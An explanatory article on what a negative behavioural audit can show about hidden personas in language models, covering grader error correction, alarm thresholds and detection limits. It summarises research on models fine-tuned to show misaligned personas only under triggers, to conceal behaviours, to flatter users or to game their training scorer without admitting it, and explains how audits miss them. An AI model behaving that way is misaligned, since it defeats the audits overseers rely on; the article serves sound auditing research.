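# The sensitivity of behavioural audits: what a negative result can and cannot show about hidden personas in a language model

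## Hidden personas, behavioural audits and the ways a negative result can arise

A behavioural audit searches for unwanted behaviour in a language model using only the model's inputs and outputs. The auditor sends prompts and checks the replies for problems. If the auditor finds too little to raise an alarm, the audit has a negative result, also called a null result. How informative that result is depends on what the auditor was looking for, and a persona that the model does not normally show is one of the harder things to detect.

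### What a persona is, and how a model can acquire a hidden one

A language model first learns, in pre-training, to predict the text of all sorts of documents, from novels to forum threads. To do this well, it needs some model of what the people in them want, how they talk and what they are likely to do next. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, call these simulated characters personas. On their account, a later phase called post-training refines one of these characters, the helpful Assistant, and anyone who chats with a commercial model is mostly dealing with that character. The three authors are unsure how complete this account is.

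An auditor can leave that question open and define a persona by behaviour alone, as a coherent set of traits, aims and manners that a model displays across many replies. A hidden persona is one that the model displays only rarely or only under some conditions, and does not report when asked.

Fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples, can shift the persona. In the best-known case, emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as computer code with deliberate security holes, gives malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Marks and his co-authors' explanation is that someone who deliberately puts security holes in a customer's program is probably not a decent assistant, so the training makes nastier characters more likely in every context. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found some support for this in *Persona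 Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They compared models' internal activity before and after such fine-tuning and isolated several "misaligned persona" features, one of which most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) partly disputes this explanation. According to that paper, the fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and stable, in which case some of the bad replies come from no coherent persona.

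Wang's group also reported that a few hundred harmless examples restored the model's good behaviour, but later work makes that look less reassuring. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. These models could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt contained a cue from the code training. In a second experiment, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest ordinary food. They asked it eight open-ended questions, each in a generic and a sea-themed version, and sampled 100 answers to each. The model gave no misaligned answers to the generic questions. It gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip", 4.3% to a question about making quick money in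 the maritime industry, and 1.4% to one about a seafood dinner party. The researchers use the term "conditional personas" and concede that their setup is small and artificial.

Asking the model who it is doesn't help much either. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used several methods to give GPT-4.1 the character of Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Every version gave much the same answer when asked its name, but when asked how a leader might silence critical journalists, one version refused and the others offered methods. One of the fine-tuned versions took on the character only when the prompt contained a particular pair of tags, and otherwise presented itself as an ordinary AI.

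### What an auditor does

The auditor first writes probes, each a single prompt or scripted conversation, which together form the probe set. The model replies to each probe, and a grader, which may be a person or another language model, decides whether the reply shows the persona. The auditor then counts the flagged replies and compares the count with an alarm threshold to reach a verdict.

That describes an audit with a fixed set of probes. In an open investigation, the auditor follows up whatever looks odd, changes approach as needed, and finally describes a behaviour in words. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used both approaches on 56 models they had trained, each with one of 14 concealed behaviours. To check that the training had worked, they ran each model through 50 scenarios written to elicit its behaviour and had a classifier score the replies from 0 to 10.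 To test auditing methods, they used a language model as the investigator and told it only that there was something to find. It questioned the target until it had written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then submitted ten guesses.

People can do the same job. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), four teams examined a model that had been trained to pursue a secret aim, pleasing the automated scorer used in its training, and never to admit it. Three teams worked out the aim. The fourth team failed, and it was the only one without access to the training data, which a purely behavioural audit also lacks. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from one exercise with four teams.

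Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool, combines features of the two designs. The starting instructions are fixed, but an auditor model improvises a conversation from each, and a judge model scores the transcripts. When Anthropic released Petri in October 2025, it reported results for 14 leading models on 111 starting instructions. Anthropic has used the tool in assessing every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

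The choice of design affects what a negative verdict means. With fixed probes and a fixed grader, an auditor can work out how often the procedure will err. An open investigation also has error rates, which can be high, but measuring them requires repeating the whole investigation many times. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an auditor model read transcripts from an ordinary Llama model with no hidden quirk added. When the prompt had forbidden the Llama model to deny having a goal, only 8% of the auditor's draws correctly concluded that there was no quirk. Under two other prompts, about half did.

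In an invented example, an auditor puts a fixed set of 500 independent probes to a model and collects one reply to each. The grader recognises 80% of the replies that show a hidden persona and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Repeated replies to the same probe would not count as independent. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), which treats a related auditing problem, counts all repeated outputs from one test item as a single outcome, because counting them separately would inflate the sample. Even if the model had no hidden persona, the grader would flag about five replies, since 1% of 500 is 5.

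### Five explanations of a negative result

Suppose that the invented audit comes out negative. The persona may simply be absent, and then the verdict is correct.

A persona may also be present when no probe has met the condition that triggers it. An auditor who put only the generic questions to the fish-recipe model would miss its persona for this reason. One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally, so an auditor who never claimed to work at Anthropic would miss that behaviour too. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) argue in *Unknown Unknowns* that behaviour tied to particular phrasings or kinds of user undermines static probing in general. Coverage, meaning whether a probe set contains the right conditions, is the hardest part of the problem when the persona is unfamiliar.

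A probe can meet the condition and still get an innocent reply. More than nine in ten answers to the fishing-trip question were harmless. In *Exposure is not manifestation*, Shin (2026) distinguishes meeting the condition from eliciting the behaviour. He instructed models to display traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and an automatic judge found the trait in only 61.4% of the replies. Six models in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) may be further examples. The paper screened 13 AuditBench models, each with a documented behaviour, using prompts that contained the model's trigger. Under criteria fixed in advance, a model passed if it showed its behaviour in more than half of its replies and clearly more often than an unmodified model did. Six of the 13 failed.

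A negative result can also arise when a reply shows the persona but the grader misses it. *RAudit* (2026) had two language models of different strength judge the same replies. The weaker judge rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet as discerning, while the stronger rated it as sycophantic. The disagreement alone does not prove the stronger judge right, but an auditor who had used only the weaker one would have seen no sign of a problem.

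Finally, an audit may detect the behaviour but leave it out of the verdict. One AuditBench model grows steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Summaries of its Petri transcripts described the rising enthusiasm, but the investigator model that read them mistook it for sycophancy. In fixed-probe audits, averaging can hide a behaviour in a similar way. Dubiński et al. warn that an overall misalignment rate can mask misalignment confined to particular questions.

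### The chance that one probe raises a flag

For a persona that is present, most of this fits into one line. Let *a* be the chance that a probe, picked at random from the probe set, meets the persona's condition, and *e* the chance that the reply then shows the persona. Let *s* be the grader's sensitivity, the chance that it flags a reply that does show the persona, and *f* its false-positive rate, the chance that it flags a reply that does not. Then

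$$P(\text{flag}) = a\,e\,s + (1 - a\,e)\,f.$$

The product *a·e* is the chance that the reply shows the persona. Its average over the probe set is the expression rate, the share of replies in which the persona appears. The first term covers replies that show the persona and are flagged by the grader, and the second covers clean replies that the grader flags by mistake. The formula assumes that the persona never appears outside its condition. It also assumes that *s* and *f* are the same for every probe; *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* needs a similar assumption for its mixture of test items that a model did and did not see in training.

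| Quantity | What it describes | Whose it is | In the invented audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | probe meets the condition | both: the condition lies in the model, the choice of prompts with the auditor | unknown |
| *e* | reply then shows the persona | the model | unknown |
| *s* | grader flags a reply that shows it | the audit | 0.80 |
| *f* | grader flags a clean reply | the audit | 0.01 |

The third column is slightly oversimplified. The wording of a question can change *e* a lot. On one probe in *Personascope*, given to the version of GPT-4.1 that needed the tags, a leading question produced a score of 0.80 and an open one 0.00. The value of *s* also depends on how obvious the persona is, so a grader that catches 80% of a crude villain's answers may catch far fewer of a subtler persona's.

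Shin's figures show how quickly the losses multiply. His prompts met the condition by construction, so *a* is 1. With *e* at 0.614, a judge that recognised 71.6% of the replies showing a trait and wrongly flagged 0.4% of the rest would flag about 44% of replies to prompts that openly asked for the trait. (Both the trait labels and the flags came from automatic judges, so the 71.6% measures agreement between machines.)

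A hidden persona is usually much harder to detect, because *a* is small. Suppose the model in the invented audit has a persona like that of the fish-recipe model, and *e* is 5%, close to the average of the three sea-themed rates above. If 10 of the 500 probes mention the sea, *a* is 0.02 and *a·e* is 0.001. The auditor should then expect 0.5 replies that show the persona and 5.4 flags in total, against 5.0 from a clean model, which is too small a difference to detect. If all 500 probes mentioned the sea, the same model and grader would yield about 25 flags.

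When *a* is zero, the formula reduces to *f*, as it does when the model has no such persona. The two cases produce the same data, so no number of further probes of the same kind can distinguish them. If *e* is low or the grader is weak, however, more probes or a better grader will eventually raise the number of flags. The formula covers the audit only up to the flag, so it doesn't account for findings lost in the summary.

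### "Not detected", "rarer than *x*" and "absent"

People who report a negative audit tend to conflate three statements. "Not detected" means that the flags stayed below the threshold, which would also happen if the grader were not working. "Rarer than *x* on these probes" describes the model's behaviour on a stated set of prompts, and the auditor has to support it with figures for *s*, *f* and the number of independent probes. "Absent" is a claim about every possible prompt, and those three figures cannot support it, because the prompts that elicit the persona may not be among the probes.

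The fish-recipe model gave no misaligned answers in 800 responses to eight generic questions. An auditor who stopped there could truthfully have reported "not detected" and could have defended "rare on these eight questions". "Absent" would have been false, because a remark about a fishing trip would have been enough to elicit misaligned behaviour.

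## Deciding what counts as a finding: the effect, the grader and the alarm threshold

To report that a persona is "rarer than *x* on these probes", an auditor needs a definition of the effect, a grader with known error rates, and a threshold for how many flags will raise the alarm, all in place before the replies come in. An auditor who picks the definition or the threshold afterwards can fit it to the result, even without meaning to.

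### Stating the effect in advance

The statement should name the persona or family of personas, the prompts that might elicit it, and the measure. The choice of prompts alone can determine the result, as it did with the fish-recipe model, which misbehaved only on sea-themed questions.

The choice between counting high-scoring replies (a rate) and averaging the scores (an intensity) also matters, because each method can miss a persona that the other would detect. Suppose a grader scores 500 replies from 0 to 10, and clean replies average 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of the 500 scores then has a standard error (its typical chance error) of about 0.045. A persona that makes every reply 0.3 points more hostile raises the mean by almost seven standard errors, but an auditor who counted only the replies scoring 7 or more would probably notice nothing. A persona that appears in 1%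 of replies and scores 10 each time raises the mean by 0.09, or two standard errors, which is easy to dismiss as chance. But it raises the count of high-scoring replies from practically zero to about five.

An auditor can also measure a difference from a reference model. If the invented audit puts the same 500 probes to a clean model and subtracts that model's flag count, the grader's false flags cancel on average, provided that it makes them equally often on both models. The difference is noisier than a single count because both counts vary by chance. With about five false flags expected from each model, the standard deviation rises from 2.2 flags to 3.1, and the smallest detectable effect grows by roughly 40%.

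Matched pairs can recover much of that loss. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for attributes that sway a model's decisions on job, loan and university applications but that the model doesn't give as a reason in its written reasoning. For each attribute, a language model wrote two versions of the same application, and the effect was the difference in acceptance rates between them. Only pairs in which the decision flipped counted as evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from ethnic minorities 6.0 percentage points more often. The paper's confidence interval, 2.7 to 9.3 points, comes from a method for two independent samples, but the paired test on the same decisions implies a standard error about half as large. An auditor who suspects a particular trigger can use the same design, asking each question once with the trigger and once without.

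### Measuring the grader

An auditor measures a grader by comparing its labels with human labels on a sample of replies. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviewers' comments on a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, it correctly labelled 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly labelled 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, so *s* was 0.87 and *f* was 0.03.

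Human labellers should not see the grader's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that its labelling form showed the grader's verdict, which tends to pull human labels towards it. The direction of a grader's errors matters as well as their number. Arcuschin's team found that the model that decided whether an attribute appeared as a reason agreed with two human annotators on 84% of 100 samples. It more often erred by finding a mention where the annotators found none, and each such mistake can remove a real bias from the results. When the team planted 40 secret biases through a model's instructions, the procedure missed six, all because of this kind of error.

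Simple software can fail too. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) re-examined their own tests of safety benchmarks and found that, for one model, the extraction program could read only 44% of the answers. It counted the rest as wrong, and this was not visible in the reported scores. They now label a result "scorer-unvalidated" if nobody has checked its scorer against a reference or human labels, and they do not treat it as confirmed.

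### Correcting the flag rate

Write θ for the true expression rate. The formula for the chance of a flag then becomes

$$\text{observed rate} = f + \theta\,(s - f).$$

False flags raise the measured rate, mostly when the true rate is low, and misses lower it, mostly when the true rate is high. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge with 30% false positives and 10% misses, whose raw rate is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above. The raw and true rates are equal at *f*/(*f* + 1 − *s*). For the invented grader that is 4.8%, so its raw flag rate overstates how often a rare persona appears and understates how often a common one does.

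Solving for θ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} - f}{s - f}.$$

If the invented audit produced 25 flags, the observed rate would be 5% and the corrected rate would be (0.05 − 0.01)/0.79, or 5.1%. Three flags would give a corrected rate of −0.5%. As *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out, the estimate is negative whenever the observed rate is below the false-positive rate. An auditor would round a negative estimate up to zero.

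The correction is least reliable for a persona about as rare as the grader's false flags, or rarer, which is the usual case in a search for hidden personas. The numerator is then a small difference between two uncertain numbers. Nine flags in 500 replies give a corrected rate of 1.0% if *f* is 1%. If *f* is really 0.5%, the answer is 1.6%, and if *f* is 2%, it is below zero. Lee and her co-authors' variance formula shows where the uncertainty comes from:

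$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right]$$

Here *p* is the observed rate among *n* replies, and the auditor has estimated *f* from *m*₀ labelled clean replies and *s* from *m*₁ labelled replies showing the persona. With *m*₀ = 200 and *m*₁ = 100, nine flags give an estimate of 1.0% plus or minus 2.3 points. More than half of the variance comes from uncertainty about *f* and less than 1% from uncertainty about *s*. For a rare persona, then, labelling more clean replies narrows the interval most. The auditor still needs an accurate estimate of *s*, because halving *s* roughly doubles the expression rate estimated from the same excess of flags.

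Published examples show how unreliable corrected estimates can be when there are few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labels of one kind for a film catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates for that catalogue were negative. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 labelled replies per condition and could only place the corrected difference between two prompting conditions between −15 and +20 percentage points.

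A weak grader makes the corrected rate less precise, because its variance grows with 1/(*s* − *f*)². The judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026) recognised about a fifth of the faults in transactions handled by AI agents. At that level, a reported fault rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 50%, although the paper treats this as a rough illustration because it measured the judge on patterns of faults, not single turns. The correction does not help when the grader flags nothing. If *f* is zero, the corrected rate is then zero whether the grader catches every case or one in a hundred.

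Researchers also disagree somewhat over whether error rates measured on one set of replies hold for another. Lee and her co-authors show that the correction stays unbiased when the test replies contain a different mix of positive and negative cases from the labelled ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, accepts this but stresses that it holds only if the judge's errors depend on whether a reply is truly positive and not on which model wrote it. He found large violations of this condition. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, *s* − *f* was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's, and the second figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In one of his comparisons, using the same error rates for two models produced a confident result in the wrong direction.

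Fiedler's remedy is to label replies from every model under study. For a hidden persona, people can check *f* by labelling some of the audited model's ordinary replies, but if the persona rarely appears, they have no examples on which to measure *s*. The auditor has to estimate *s* from known personas instead, and a grader tuned on those may have learned to look for threats and insults, which a courteous persona that gives bad financial advice would never produce.

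Srivastav and colleagues measured how much describing the target behaviour improves a grader's accuracy. They gave language-model judges replies from test systems, and half of the replies contained one of ten manipulative behaviours, such as false claims of expertise or covert advertising. Some prompts described the specific behaviour, while others referred only to manipulation in general. Removing the description raised the share of manipulative replies that OpenAI's o3 missed from 22% to 52%, and the share of clean replies that Claude Opus 4 flagged from 15% to 66%. The behaviours were deliberately obvious, so a subtle and unfamiliar persona would probably be harder to detect.

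### Clean controls and the alarm threshold

Since some flags are false, the auditor needs to know how many a model without the persona would produce. Analytical chemists have long had the same problem, because an instrument can give a reading even when the sample contains none of the substance being measured. In 1968 Lloyd Currie found that his colleagues' definitions of the detection limit gave values spanning a factor of nearly 1,000, according to *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, an account of his work by NIST, the US standards institute. He distinguished the critical level, the reading above which an analyst may claim a detection, from the detection limit, the true amount that can be expected to produce such a reading.

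Laboratories still work this way. For a tuberculosis test, *Development and preliminary evaluation toward a new tuberculosis treatment monitoring tool* began by setting the "limit of blank", the highest reading likely from a sample without the substance being measured. The researchers took 120 readings from blank samples over three days, using two batches of reagent and two machines, and set the limit at the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations. If the readings follow a bell curve, 5% of blanks exceed that limit. The limit of detection must be higher, at the lowest concentration that the test detects consistently.

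In an audit, the blanks are clean controls. These are models believed to lack the persona, and they go through the same probes and grader. In the invented audit, a clean model would produce 5 false flags on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2, so the chemists' formula gives 8.7 and would put the alarm at 9 flags. But counts this small don't follow a bell curve, and the exact binomial calculation gives a clean model a 6.7% chance of 9 or more flags, a 3.1% chance of 10 or more and a 1.3% chance of 11 or more. Setting the alarm at 10 therefore keeps the false-alarm rate near 3%.

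The critical level is 10 flags, but this alone does not establish what the audit can reliably find. A persona that shows in 1.3% of replies brings the expected count to exactly 10, but the audit would raise the alarm only slightly more than half the time.

The threshold also depends on an accurate estimate of *f*. One clean run with 5 flags is compatible with any *f* from about 0.3% to 2.3%. Ten clean runs with 50 flags in total narrow the range to 0.7–1.3%, but if *f* were 1.3%, an alarm at 10 flags would still go off for about 12% of clean models. It helps to use several different clean models, since they may not all attract false flags equally. If *f* were 0.5% for half of them and 1.5% for the rest, the average would still be 1%, but the false-alarm rate would be about 11%. An earlier version of the audited model is a convenient control, but if it already had the persona, the comparison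 would hide it.

The threshold also changes how graders compare. The table applies Srivastav's measured error rates to an audit of 500 replies, with the alarm set 1.645 standard deviations above the clean mean. The last column gives the expression rate that would raise the average count to this threshold, where the alarm has about an even chance of going off.

| Grader | Told what to look for | *s* | *f* | False flags expected from a clean model | Expression rate with even odds of an alarm |
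|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | yes | 0.88 | 0.10 | 50 | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 0.80 | 0.19 | 95 | 4.7% |
| o3 | yes | 0.78 | 0.10 | 50 | 3.2% |
| o3 | no | 0.48 | 0.03 | 15 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | yes | 0.93 | 0.15 | 75 | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | no | 0.98 | 0.66 | 330 | 10.9% |

Without a description, o3 misses over half of the manipulative replies but still does as well here as GPT-4.1 does with one, because o3 so rarely flags a clean reply. Claude Opus 4 catches nearly all of them but does worst. For a rare persona, an auditor should often give up some sensitivity to reduce false flags. But these error rates are averages over ten behaviours, and the paper reports that judges found emotional manipulation much harder to identify than false authority. An average *s* of 0.48 could include behaviours that o3 almost never catches.

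People can also read the flagged replies and discard those flagged by mistake, which takes little time when there are only a dozen. These readers are then part of the grader, so the auditor has to measure *s* and *f* for the combination. The readers also have to check the flagged replies from the clean controls in the same way, or the threshold no longer applies.

### Testing for many personas at once

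Most auditors look for more than one persona. Suppose the invented audit searches the same 500 replies for 20 personas, each with its own grader and an alarm at 10 flags. If the false alarms are independent, a model with none of these personas has a 47% chance of setting off at least one alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Keeping the overall rate below 5% allows each of the 20 tests a rate of 0.25%, which raises the alarm threshold from 10 flags to 13.

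The higher alarm threshold makes the audit less sensitive. With 190 personas, the threshold would be 15 flags. A persona that shows in 2.5% of replies produces 15 flags on average, so an audit for that persona alone would catch it about 93% of the time, while an audit that also tested for 189 others would catch it about 53% of the time. Most of this loss comes from the first 30 personas, which already require a threshold of 14 flags. The next 160 raise it by only one.

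Arcuschin's team faced this problem on a larger scale. A language model proposed the attributes to test after reading 30 of the applications but none of the audited model's decisions, so the decisions could not influence the choice. After a first filter, 30 to 190 attributes per audited model remained, and the correction set the false-alarm rate for each at between 0.0003 and 0.0016. The correction counted every attribute that entered testing, including those the team later dropped. The team also checked the results at several stages. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm, so the team required stronger evidence at the early stages.

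With 1,000 to 2,000 pairs of applications, the smallest effect that the procedure could detect 80% of the time was about 4 to 5 percentage points. At 1,600 pairs, this limit was 4.6 points at the 0.1% significance level. It would have been 3.1 points for a single test at the usual 5% level, so the correction for multiple tests raised it by about half. Requiring detection 95% of the time would raise it by roughly another fifth. These figures assume that the decision flips in 20% of pairs, the top of the observed range, and the limit is lower when fewer decisions flip.

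The team's 52 reported biases had a median size of 3.1 points, below that typical limit, so the procedure probably missed others of similar size. When the team repeated one of its loan audits with five random seeds, it found a gender bias every time but a preference for proficient English only four times. The paper describes its effect sizes as lower bounds because the strict threshold suppresses borderline cases. That is a good reason to think there are more biases than the paper lists, but not that each one is larger than reported, since an estimate that clears a high threshold is more likely than most to have been inflated by chance.

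An auditor can also measure false discoveries directly, by testing hypotheses known to have no real effect behind them. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) does this for patterns in a model's mistakes, such as a higher error rate on long questions. Its procedure, JANUS, starts from a fixed list of yes/no properties of the test questions and compares the error rate on questions with and without each property. It then shuffles the yes/no labels among the questions without moving the recorded errors. A shuffled property, or decoy, has no real connection with the errors, so any difference it shows is due to chance. For a hidden persona, the property might be "the prompt mentions the sea", and the flags would replace the errors.

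With *L* real properties and *K* decoys, the estimated share of false discoveries at a threshold τ is

$$\widehat{\text{FDP}}(\tau) = \frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{\max(1, R(\tau))},$$

where *D* is the number of decoys that pass the threshold and *R* the number of real properties that do. If 4 of 200 decoys pass, about 0.2 of 10 real properties should pass by luck, and if 2 do pass, the estimate is 10%. JANUS takes the lowest threshold that keeps the estimate at or below 10%. It then rechecks the survivors on questions set aside for the purpose and keeps only those that still show a difference of at least 10 percentage points in the same direction.

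Repantis's team tested how often this goes wrong by shuffling the errors themselves, so that no real pattern could remain, and running the procedure 50,000 times for each of three sets of questions. The procedure confirmed at least one false pattern in 3.3%, 2.6% and 8.5% of runs. With the same recheck, the Benjamini–Hochberg method, a standard correction that limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, did so in 1.4% to 1.6% of runs. Much of the difference on the worst set came from using only 100 decoys for 41 properties. With 1,000 decoys, the rate on that set fell from 8.4% to 3.7%. The team claims no advantage over the standard method, and an auditor who can use that method has little reason to prefer decoys.

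The procedure also missed most moderate effects. On samples from two public benchmarks, JANUS confirmed nothing. In simulations with samples of the same sizes, it confirmed a true difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. To be confirmed 80% of the time, the difference had to be about 37 points in one case and 47 in the other. More questions would lower those two differences, but not below the 10-point minimum that the researchers had fixed in advance. A true difference of 8 points would fail the recheck more often as the sample grew.

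## Calculating the smallest effect that the sample can reveal

Once an auditor has fixed the alarm threshold, they can calculate the detection limit, which here means the lowest expression rate at which the alarm goes off 95% of the time. The limit depends only on the number of probes, the grader's error rates and the threshold, so the auditor can calculate it before sending any probes. The simplest case is an audit that finds nothing.

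### When nothing turns up

Suppose that a persona shows in a fraction θ of replies, that the probes are independent and that the grader never errs. One reply is clean with probability 1 − θ, so all *n* replies are clean with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of θ at which a completely clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-\theta)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

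The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 500 probes, the exact limit is 0.597% and the approximation gives 0.6%. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?".

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, used the rule to warn their fellow surgeons. They collected published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through damage to a major blood vessel. The upper limit on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series. A limit of 12% corresponds to about 25 patients, so a surgeon who has operated on 25 patients without such an outcome has learned very little about its risk if it is rare.

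A grader that misses some of the replies that show the persona raises the limit. If it catches a share *s* of them and never flags a clean reply, the chance that it flags a given reply is θ*s*, and the limit becomes (1 − 0.05^(1/*n*))/*s*. For 500 probes and an *s* of 0.8, the limit is 0.75%.

The 95% means that if the true rate were at or above the limit, a clean result would come up at most 5% of the time. It does not mean, as people often assume, that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on which rates were plausible beforehand. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much prior knowledge can change the limit. In an example they take from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, an established contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a new one has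 caused none in 167. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk. If doctors start from the old agent's record and think it unlikely that the new one is five times worse, the 95% limit drops to 0.11%.

For an unfamiliar persona there is usually no such record, so the cautious limit seems the better choice. But caution about one quantity can cause an error in another. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% when the rule-of-three limit was used as the test's false-positive rate, but 5.3% with Winkler and colleagues' own estimate of that rate. An auditor who always uses the upper limit for the grader's false-positive rate will likewise dismiss too many genuine flags.

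### The invented audit under two alarm rules

Suppose that people read every flagged reply in the invented audit, and that one confirmed case is enough to raise the alarm. If they throw out every false flag and keep every genuine one, the audit misses the persona only when it confirms nothing:

$$(1 - 0.8\,\theta)^{500} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta = 0.75\%.$$

A clean model gives the readers about five false flags to check. To keep the false-alarm rate below 5%, they must confirm no more than about one false flag in a hundred.

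Now suppose that nobody checks the flags and the alarm needs 10 of them. The auditor has to find the flag rate *p* at which 500 probes produce nine flags or fewer only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{9}\binom{500}{k}p^k(1-p)^{500-k} = 0.05.$$

The solution is a *p* of 3.12%, or 15.6 expected flags. (The Poisson distribution, a common shortcut for rare events, gives 15.7.) Taking out the false flags as before gives the expression rate:

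$$\theta = \frac{0.0312 - 0.01}{0.80 - 0.01} = 2.7\%.$$

At that rate, about 13.4 of the 500 replies show the persona on average. The grader correctly flags 10.7 of them and wrongly flags 4.9 others.

| True expression rate | Detection rate if one confirmed case suffices | Detection rate if the alarm needs 10 unchecked flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 87% | 17% |
| 0.75% | 95% | 28% |
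| 1% | 98% | 41% |
| 2% | over 99.9% | 83% |
| 2.7% | over 99.9% | 95% |

Reading a handful of replies therefore cuts the detection limit by a factor of 3.6. The advantage grows with the size of the audit. With 2,000 probes, the limit with hand-checking falls in proportion, to 0.19%. Without checking, a clean model would produce about 20 false flags, so the alarm threshold would have to rise to 29 to keep the false-alarm rate near 3%. The limit would then fall only to 1.2%. In still larger audits without checking, the limit shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of probes, so halving it takes about four times as many probes.

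Statisticians call the detection rate the power of a test, and many accept less than 95%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020), a survey of experiments on language systems, uses the customary minimum of 80%. By that standard, the invented audit's limits would be 0.40% with hand-checking and 1.9% without. Readers can compare the limits of two audits only if they know which standard each auditor used.

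The detection limit describes the procedure. Once the result is in, the auditor can calculate a separate upper limit on the expression rate. If the unchecked audit produces 5 flags, about as many as a clean model would produce, the 95% upper limit is 1.4%. If it produces 9, the most that still counts as negative, the upper limit is 2.7%, the same as the detection limit. A clean model would produce zero flags less than 1% of the time, so an auditor who sees none should suspect that the grader has stopped working or that its false-positive rate is lower than 1%.

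### Comparing two models

Often the question is whether one model misbehaves more than another, for instance whether an update has made a persona more frequent. The minimum detectable effect is then the smallest difference that the test will find with a stated power. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for two models, A and B, that answer the same *n* independent questions:

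$$\delta = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B}{n}}$$

The *z* terms come from the normal distribution and are 1.96 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 for 80% power. σ² is the average variance in a model's scores that arises because it may answer the same question differently each time. Averaging the scores of *K* answers per question divides that variance by *K*. ω² measures how much the gap between the two models' expected scores varies from question to question. It is smaller when both models score low on the same questions, which is why Miller recommends comparing them question by question.

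In Miller's example there are 198 questions, each σ² is 1/6 and ω² is 1/9. Sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. The value of 1/9 is a slip, because the variances and covariance that Miller gives make ω² equal to 1/12. With that value, the minimum detectable effect falls from 12.9% to 6.8%.

The smallest detectable effect cannot fall below 5.7% with these 198 questions, however many answers the evaluator samples, because repeated answers do not reduce ω². Using the same effort to ask 1,980 different questions once each would lower it to 4.1%. New questions are therefore more useful than repeats, provided that somebody can write that many independent ones.

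Bounding one model's rate is much easier than detecting a difference between two. To bound a rate, the auditor compares one count with a fixed expectation, and if that expectation is zero, a single confirmed case refutes it. A comparison between models is subject to chance error in two counts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives figures for both. A model that gives harmful replies 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of giving none in 299 prompts. Showing that an update has halved that 1% rate takes about 3,679 prompts for each model, at 80% power and a one-sided 5% false-alarm rate. With only 299 prompts each, the old model would average about three harmful replies and the new one about 1.5, and the likely ranges of those counts overlap too much to tell the models apart.

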